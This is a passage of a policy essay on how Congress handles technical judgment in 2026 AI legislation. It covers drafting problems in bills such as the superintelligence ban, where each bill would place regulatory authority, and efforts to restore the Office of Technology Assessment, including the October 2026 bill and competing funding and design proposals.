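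The threshold in Anthropic's draft had precedents. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, has similar language, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company supported that law. In June 2026, four months before the leak, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft with the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Their draft used the definition mainly to require companies to publish a plan for managing such risks, while Anthropic's would have used it to limit when the government could act. The same figures would therefore protect the company more under Anthropic's draft.

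*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. The company's spokesperson said the draft represented proposals it had promoted since June, when it published them as a framework for governments (Anthropic, 2026). Lobbyists have long given Congress model legislation, and this case is well documented. There is less evidence for the broader claim that AI companies are circulating draft bills. According to Semafor, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that several "serious" proposals were circulating in Congress, but that is not evidence that companies wrote them.

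Congressional offices use commercial chatbots to write some legislative text. In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded." Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members for a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. One Republican aide used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help generate the members' questions. House guidance forbids staff to finalize legislation with AI, but most of those interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had enforced them.

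The Post's examples concern routine work, and none shows a chatbot influencing AI policy in its maker's favor. Error is the more immediate risk, since staff said the tools sometimes fabricated bills. Offices with few specialists, which have the most to gain from these tools, are also the least able to catch such mistakes.

### Defining superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how hard it is to write a definition that will hold up. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set safety rules.

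*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity." The second covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so.

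Under the second definition, a court would have to decide whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or an expert, how many tasks make a broad range, and how much work counts as an easy modification. Current chatbots write software, translate and draft legal documents better than most adults, so on one natural reading they already qualify, though they do not if the comparison is with the best expert in every field. The word "match" is also confusing, because superintelligence usually means ability well beyond the human level.

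The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the ban "would criminalize today's AI." The objection is serious because the bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague to tell people what it forbids. The sponsors' separate pause on new development suggests that they mainly wanted to stop further advances, but a ban on deployment could apply to products already on sale. *Reason* also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The narrower ban would also need careful drafting, because AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments.

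Better technical advice would probably have caught these ambiguities, but it could not have supplied an agreed definition because researchers do not have one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft avoids part of the problem by applying its main duties to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to verify, but a small company could build a dangerous model without being subject to those duties.

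### Where the bills place technical judgment

Most of the main proposals of 2026 would leave detailed judgments about AI to the executive branch. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would assign evaluations to a Commerce Department center led by an appointee of the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Three later bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would each create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the publication *Transformer* (December 2026).

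A bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk.

| Proposal | Who would judge the technology | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department center | Large developers publish safety plans |
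| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order companies to slow or shut down a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level agency | Write rules and review models during a pause |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, then a federal judge | Block a release above the harm threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | New Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
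| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New Commerce regulator | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New Commerce regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Delegation of this kind does not prove that Congress lacks expertise. Congress also leaves drug approval to the Food and Drug Administration, and no legislature could test every new AI model itself. A regulator can hire engineers, demand confidential data and change its tests without a new law.

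Congress still has to decide how much discretion to give the regulator, and later judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The choice between the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills depends partly on whether tests before release can detect dangerous abilities reliably enough to justify delaying a product. If Congress gets its answer from Commerce, it will be relying on the agency it is supposed to oversee, as members complained of doing in the 1960s. Only a separate October 2026 bill, for a new technology office, would add technical advice inside Congress.

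Vague drafting has also become riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress leaves a term such as "superintelligence" unclear, a court, rather than the regulator's engineers, may decide what it means.

### Why there is still no frontier AI law

The dispute over state laws has done more visible damage to federal legislation than technical confusion has. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had sponsored the provision, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state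 laws* (2026) noted that this idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism. By December she was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

Experts could estimate what it costs a company to follow different rules in different states, but they could not decide whether California should be free to set stricter rules than Congress, which is a question about power. Even though Anthropic wants a national standard, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that a federal law should override state rules only on the specific safety matters the law covers.

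Members of Congress had debated privacy for years and understood it fairly well, but a national privacy bill still failed in 2022. A House committee approved it 53–2, but it never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californians objected that it would weaken their state's law. Congress can act on AI when the parties agree. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

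Partisan disagreement has narrowed what a bill can contain. The bipartisan report of the previous Congress discussed discrimination by AI systems, but the June 2026 draft left the subject out. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets the omission as a response to Republicans, who had come to find the subject unacceptable. The White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). These objections did not come from a failure to understand the technology.

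Lobbying is harder to separate from expertise. Moran reports that six large technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. A super PAC called Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 supporting candidates who favored lighter regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who wanted safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). These figures show that both sides are trying to influence Congress, but not which votes or clauses they changed. Lobbyists probably have more influence over an office that cannot check their technical claims, and the fall in committee staff since the 1980s would make that worse, though more experts would not remove the threat of an expensive election campaign.

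The careers of the technically trained members are the closest thing to a test of whether a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to AI legislation, and they count against that idea. Obernolte led the House task force and then co-wrote a 269-page bill with a Democrat, but the bill still became part of the dispute over state laws. Foster, Beyer and Lieu have not produced a frontier AI law either. Four members out of 535 is a small sample, and a Congress with many more like them might bargain differently.

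California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, although many state legislatures have fewer staff than Congress, and South Dakota's lawmakers have no full-time staff. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. A legislature can evidently pass an AI law without much expertise of its own, but it may then find it easiest to require what companies already do.

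## Attempts to restore the office, 2001–2026

Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and filling its board, because the 1972 act that created the office is still in force. Under the act, the Speaker appoints the board's six House members and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoints its six senators. The board would then choose a director, who would hire the staff. Chuck Grassley, who became president pro tempore in January 2025, once sat on OTA's board and defended the office in the Senate in 1995.

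Restoring the office's funding alone would also bring back the old rules, under which an ordinary member could not request a full assessment. Supporters have therefore tried both to fund the office and to amend the act.

### Bills and funding requests before 2026

In 2001, Rush Holt, a New Jersey physicist, introduced a bill to re-establish the office, but it never reached a vote of the full House. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article in a newspaper sympathetic to the cause, he asked for funding without success in 2009 and 2010 and repeatedly offered budget amendments for the same purpose. After Holt left Congress, Bill Foster took up the effort with a letter in December 2015, which also brought no funding.

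Supporters came closest to restoring the office in 2019, soon after Democrats won back the House. Democratic appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, as Cahlink (2019) reported in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, and the House Appropriations Committee approved the money by voice vote. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending act for fiscal 2020 did not include the money.

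That September Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and rewrite its rules. Fifty Democrats and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York, cosponsored it. By Duffany's count, the next version, in 2022, had 31 cosponsors and the 2023 version had 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored Senate versions with Democratic colleagues in 2019 and 2023, but his staff said in 2025 that he did not plan to sponsor another.

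Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022 and still did not fund the office, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain these failures. Most Democrats seem to have thought that restoring the office was a good idea but not worth a political fight.

House Democrats kept requesting funding for OTA anyway. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, Takano (2024) asked appropriators for $6 million to restore what he called the "already authorized" office. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026. No Republican signed their letter, and OTA remained unfunded.

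### The bill of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, Takano introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946) with fellow Democrats Foster, Don Beyer and Sean Casten and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte's support matters because he led the House's AI task force and no Republican had cosponsored the previous two House versions. Casten is confident of his ability to evaluate energy technologies, but said in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from Beyer's office, that he could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or genetic engineering. This is a good argument for a shared office, since even a Congress with many more scientists would have few in any one field.

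The bill would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The office could take on scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities, companies or research groups. It would have to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. The bill specifies no funding.

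Takano and the same three Democrats had worked out many of the details in an earlier bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), though they may have changed some since. Most of the 2023 bill's provisions respond to complaints about the old OTA.

| Provision | Bill | Problem at the old OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may request a full assessment | 2023 | Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start one |
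| Each party's members get an equal number of assessments, as far as practicable | 2023 | Until 1995, every House committee's request came through a Democratic chair |
| Majority and minority leaders appoint the board jointly | 2023 | The Speaker and the president pro tempore made the appointments |
| Briefings and advice on draft bills need no board review | 2023 | OTA mainly served committees |
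| Questions get an answer within two weeks | 2026 | Assessments took one to two years |
| Specialists join while on leave from their employers | 2023; 2026 with a one-year limit | OTA had a capped permanent staff and relied on contractors |
| The office coordinates with GAO and CRS | 2023 and 2026 | Critics accused OTA of duplication |

The 2023 bill would also have required the board to hold an annual meeting where any member could suggest subjects, and to tell the appropriations subcommittees each year how many requests the office had received and what it had done about them. Such a record could have helped OTA in 1995, when its defenders relied heavily on testimonials.

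The rule on equal numbers would be hard to apply if one party submitted far more requests than the other, which could easily happen because few Republicans have asked for the office to be restored. If Democrats submitted 20 good requests and Republicans four, the office would have to turn down most of the Democrats' requests or accept an imbalance that critics could call bias. Under joint appointment, a party leader who disliked the office could refuse to agree on a board.

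The one-year limit on borrowed specialists is also too short for long studies. OTA's assessments took 18 months on average (Graves and Schuman, 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*), so even a specialist who joined at the start of a typical study would leave before it was finished. Specialists on leave from AI companies would bring current knowledge, but they might have to assess products made by an employer they expected to rejoin. The office would need rules to keep them from assessing those products.

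The bill had not become law by early December. Congress can still pass it this session, but otherwise it will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The 1972 act will not expire, so appropriators could fund the office even if the bill fails.

A coalition of research organizations, advocacy groups and individual experts is asking them to do that. In a November 19 letter to the leaders of both parties, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), the coalition asks for $20 million to restart OTA in the next Congress. It suggests that Congress could provide the money as early as the spending law that must replace a temporary one expiring in December. It wants Congress to work on the funding and the bill at the same time, and to let the restarted office recommend changes to its own rules.

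Funding the office first would mean opening it under the rules that left most members with little stake in it. A director could reduce this problem by offering briefings and short papers to every member from the start, which the old law already allowed.

### Fast answers and long studies

Erica Goldman, who works on policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, thinks the main task is to get members of Congress to use the office. In the federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she borrows a test from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who argue that advice affects decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision its users face and reaches them in time, credible if they trust its accuracy, and legitimate if they believe the process behind it was fair. Cash and colleagues found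 that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others.

Goldman argues that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. She writes that it "ultimately closed because of a lack of demand," since too few members ever used it. She is right that OTA lacked a broad base of users, but the committees that were allowed to use it clearly wanted its work. Graves and Schuman report that it received many more requests than it could accommodate.

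The bill's two-week deadline would make the office's work more relevant to Congress's immediate needs but could make it less credible. OTA's reports had earned trust partly because dozens of outsiders reviewed them, and nobody can organize that in two weeks. The 2023 bill sensibly limited quick help to what the office could provide from existing research and its staff's knowledge. In two weeks, the office could usefully tell a senator what researchers already know about the reliability of safety tests for AI models, but finding out whether a particular test works would take much longer.

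FAS expects the new office to answer urgent questions quickly and to produce deeper assessments of long-term issues, according to its statement on the bill, *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. The assessments can help with the quick answers, since analysts who have spent a year on a subject can answer questions about it in an afternoon. But the two services also compete for the same people. An office that is short of staff will tend to delay its long studies to answer members' questions, which are usually more urgent.

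Whether one office can do both depends largely on its budget, which the bill leaves open. The coalition puts OTA's appropriation in its last full year at $48 million in today's money. Congress then allowed the agency 143 staff, so that comes to about $336,000 a position, including contractors and other purchases. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about 60 positions and $6 million for about 18.

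At the rate OTA worked in the mid-1980s, 60 people could finish six to eight assessments a year and 18 people about two, if they did nothing else. Congress has 535 voting members, and if each asked one question a year, the office would have to answer about ten a week. An office of 60 could probably provide both assessments and quick answers on a modest scale if it kept some analysts entirely on long studies. An office of 18 would have to choose between them, and quick answers would be better because they would give more members a reason to keep the office open.

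### Enlarge STAA, revive OTA, or do both

In a report for Harvard's Ash Center, Graves and Schuman compared three designs. Congress could give GAO's technology team, STAA, more money and autonomy, revive OTA with new procedures, or do both and divide the work. They preferred the third. Under that plan, STAA would do most of what OTA used to do, concentrating on federal programs and spending. A smaller new body called the Technology Assessment Service would watch for emerging technologies and work more nimbly than GAO's bureaucracy might allow.

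Enlarging STAA is the easiest of these to carry out because the team already has trained staff and an established method. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body Congress created, takes this approach. It would write STAA into law for ten years and provide $13.4 million a year. That is only about $81,000 for each of the 166 people STAA had in 2024, so it could hardly replace what GAO already spends on the team. STAA would also have to tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyze, and it would run its own fellowship program.

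The draft would leave the head of GAO in charge of STAA, so a dispute over something else could still damage STAA. A law protecting STAA's existence would not protect the rest of GAO, on which STAA depends. When House Republicans tried to halve GAO's budget in 2025, Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned appropriators that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance and curtail its investment in science and technology, according to Duffany. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a 2027 bill that would again cut GAO's budget, according to the committee's Democrats in *Legislative Branch*.

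A revived OTA would have its own budget line and a board of members of Congress with a reason to defend it. Schuman, who now heads the American Governance Institute, still wanted a separately funded office in 2025, though he found it "difficult to imagine" under the circumstances. A separate budget line would keep the office out of GAO's disputes, but OTA's separate line also allowed Congress to abolish it in a single appropriation. The new office would start without the network of experts and the working habits that OTA took years to build.

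The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has also drafted a cheaper way to connect members with experts. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the small advisory office that the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended in 2019. The office's advisor and deputy, one from CRS and the other from STAA, would direct members' questions to the right experts, hold monthly briefings and do some research when nobody else could. This would help members' offices that do not know whom to ask, but would add very little capacity for new studies. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to introduce both drafts.

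In principle, doing both, as Graves and Schuman proposed, looks best. STAA is well suited to judging how agencies buy and use AI, because GAO can demand records and follow up on its recommendations. A small office under a bipartisan board could handle questions that come up while members write laws for private companies. But the plan dates from January 2020, when STAA was growing and Congress seemed ready to spend more. Funding a new office from GAO's budget might leave Congress with two weak bodies instead of one fairly strong one.

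### Objections to a new office

Duplication is a more serious objection now than it was in 1995. Grassley pointed out then that only 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, while 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates in those fields. About a quarter of STAA's staff now have doctorates. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that his agency can "meet almost any congressional S&T [science and technology] need." Thomas has an institutional interest in saying so, but GAO now offers quick consultations, short explainers and full assessments, which is most of what the 2026 bill would require of a new office.

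The coalition replies that the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and CRS prevent them from replacing OTA, but it gives no examples. It could have cited the 22 months GAO took to answer two senators' questions about generative AI, though OTA was not much faster, averaging 18 months. A stronger argument is that members of both parties would oversee the new office and help choose its subjects, while STAA answers to one official whom the president nominates.

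The objection to the cost is weaker. In 1995 David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still argued for abolishing it as an example of thrift. The coalition's $20 million is less than 0.4 percent of the $5.4 billion in the House committee's bill for the legislative branch, which excludes the Senate's own costs. But that bill is $125 million below the previous year's level, so appropriators would have to take the money from something else or raise the total.

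Supporters answer that OTA saved far more than it cost, but they sometimes overstate the case. The 34 Democrats who wrote to appropriators in 2025 credited its studies with the repeal of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal program to make substitutes for oil and gas, and with saving tens of billions of dollars. Falling oil prices had also undermined that program, so OTA deserves only part of the credit.

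The fear of partisan capture is the hardest objection to answer in advance. Adam Keiper, writing in *The New Atlantis* in 2004, traced Republican opposition to a belief that the old office was biased. The campaign to restore it, run almost entirely by Democrats, has done little to change that belief. Letting every member request studies could make matters worse if members started requesting them to use against the other party.

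Goldman's answer draws on OTA's recovery. In the 1970s board members had their own aides working inside the agency, and the board was involved in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. The board later withdrew from both, and by 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. The recovery is encouraging, but it took most of a decade, and a new office might not get that long.

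The coalition is also more politically varied than the list of House sponsors. Its signatories include Kevin Kosar of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and Graves, who now runs the Foundation for American Innovation, as well as Daniel Correa of FAS. They disagree about how to regulate AI but want Congress to have its own experts. Their support makes it easier for a Republican to back the office, but so far Obernolte is the only Republican whose name is on the House bill.
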